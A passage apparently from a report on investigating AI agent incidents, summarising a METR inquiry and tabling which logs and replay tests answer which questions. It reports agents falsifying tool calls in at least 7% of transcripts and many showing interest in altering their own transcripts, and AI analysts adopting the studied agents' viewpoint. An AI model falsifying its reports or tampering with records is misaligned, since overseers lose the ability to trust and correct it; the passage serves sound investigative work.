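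METR's wording is cautious for good reasons. Agents had falsified tool calls in at least 7% of the transcripts, and many transcripts had gaps. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out having missed more convincing ones.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR left much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran the same model. METR reports that these analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Some results also depended heavily on how the investigators defined a category. By a strict standard, about 20% of the agents showed an interest in altering their own transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

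Most importantly, METR couldn't run the model behind the other 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers had no access either. With access, METR could have tested the conclusion about motive directly by giving new copies of the model a full description of the scorer and seeing whether they still tried to find out more about it. Without that test, the conclusion rests on what the agents wrote and did, which is strong evidence of what they discussed and planned but weaker evidence of what caused their behaviour.

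Readers of the public report have less evidence than METR did. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the reasoning traces. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

### Which records answer which questions

The last two rows of the table describe tests that an investigator can run if the records are complete enough.

| Record or test | Questions it can answer | Questions it can't answer by itself |
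|---|---|---|
| Log of actions and messages | What did the agent do and receive, and in what order? | Did a particular message change the outcome? |
| Independent log of tool calls | Did the agent report its actions correctly? | Was its stated reason the real one? |
| Declared intent, observation and inference | What reason did the agent give at the time, and when did it change its plan? | Did that reason lead to the action, and what did the agent leave out? |
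| Links rebuilt from a log | Which later actions seem to have used earlier results? | Did a result influence the agent without reappearing in a later action? |
| Claims linked to evidence | What evidence and assumptions does the argument for a claim contain? | How did the model arrive at the claim? |
| Recorded tool results, used for mock replay | Would another model or prompt reach the same verdict from the same evidence? | How did the original model reach its verdict? |
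| Exact replay | What did the model write, including any hidden trace? | Which parts of that text affected the answer? |
| Repeated replay with one element changed | Does the outcome generally depend on that element? | Which untested elements mattered, and how did the influence work inside the network? |
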